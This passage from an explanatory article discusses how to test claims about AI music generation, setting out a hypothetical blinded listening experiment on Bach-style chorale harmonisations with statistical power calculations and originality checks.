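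The task must involve composing. Kader and Karmaker point out that one set of questions on music generation, about how a melody should continue, tests language models' understanding of music rather than their ability to compose.

Researchers can also compare many outputs statistically, as Seo did with 199 pieces from the network. On a scale where 1 means both hands play the same number of notes, the network averaged 0.66 and Beethoven 0.82. The rhythms of the two hands also coincided more in the network's pieces (0.60 against 0.46). The network's typical output therefore differed from Beethoven's in ways that one showcase excerpt could not reveal. Seo gives only averages, so the figures don't show how often someone could recognise an individual piece. Lerch and colleagues add that a system could match such statistics perfectly by reproducing its training music.

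Checkable tasks are usually the better starting point for testing claims about what a system can do, because the tester can choose demands the developer did not foresee. Listeners are still needed to judge whether the result works as music.

### A model test

Suppose a company claims that people who know Bach's chorales can't tell its program's harmonisations of new tunes from those of human specialists. Independent experimenters could test the claim like this:

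1. They publish the claim, the planned analysis and a margin of five percentage points around chance. The company hands over the finished program and a list of its training music.
2. Composers write 200 new tunes in the style of Lutheran hymns. Bach never harmonised these tunes, so the program cannot reproduce his versions. Each tune comes with a required key for the cadence in the middle, drawn at random from five.
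3. Twenty specialists harmonise ten tunes each. The program harmonises all 200, and the experimenters keep its first answer each time. A simple Markov-chain program does the same.
4. Software plays every version with the same organ sound and at the same tempo.
5. The experimenters recruit 120 listeners who can tell Bach's chorales from those of his contemporaries in at least 16 of 20 pairs. Someone guessing would manage this only 0.6% of the time.
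6. Each listener hears 30 pairs in random order. Both versions in a pair have the same tune, and the listener must say which one a machine wrote. The human version competes with the company's program in 20 pairs and with the Markov chain in ten.

The company's program would receive 2,400 judgements, 12 for each tune. Suppose that accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 15 points between tunes and 10 points between listeners. The standard error of the average is then

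√(0.15²/200 + 0.10²/120 + 0.2175/2,400) ≈ 0.017

where 0.2175 is the remaining variance of a single answer. If the true average is 50%, the test has about an 81% chance of showing that it lies within the margin. The calculation ignores differences between the specialists, so a pilot study should check whether some of them are much easier to recognise than others.

The Markov chain shows whether the test is hard enough. If listeners identify it less than, for example, 75% of the time, the experimenters should not treat a pass by the company's program as evidence of skill. They should also look at individual scores and bring back anyone who identifies the company's program in at least 16 of 20 pairs to judge tunes they have not heard. If everyone were guessing, the expected number of listeners in the whole group with a score that high would be less than one.

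Three further checks need no extra listening by the 120 people. Five harmony teachers could mark 40 versions by specialists and 40 by the program as if they were exam answers, without knowing who or what wrote them. Low marks for both would mean that the program had only matched mediocre work. Software could count how often the program reached the required key. A program that ignored the request would still reach it for about 40 of the 200 tunes. Software could also compare every version with Bach's chorales and flag any less original than 95% of the specialists' versions. This would flag about ten of the program's versions even if the program copied no more than the specialists did.

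Finding 120 suitable listeners would be the hardest part. If one in four volunteers passed the screening, the experimenters would need about 480 volunteers. With 30-second versions, the main test would take each listener about half an hour, plus time to answer. It would collect 3,600 answers, compared with the 27,000 that Deezer's survey collected about three tracks.
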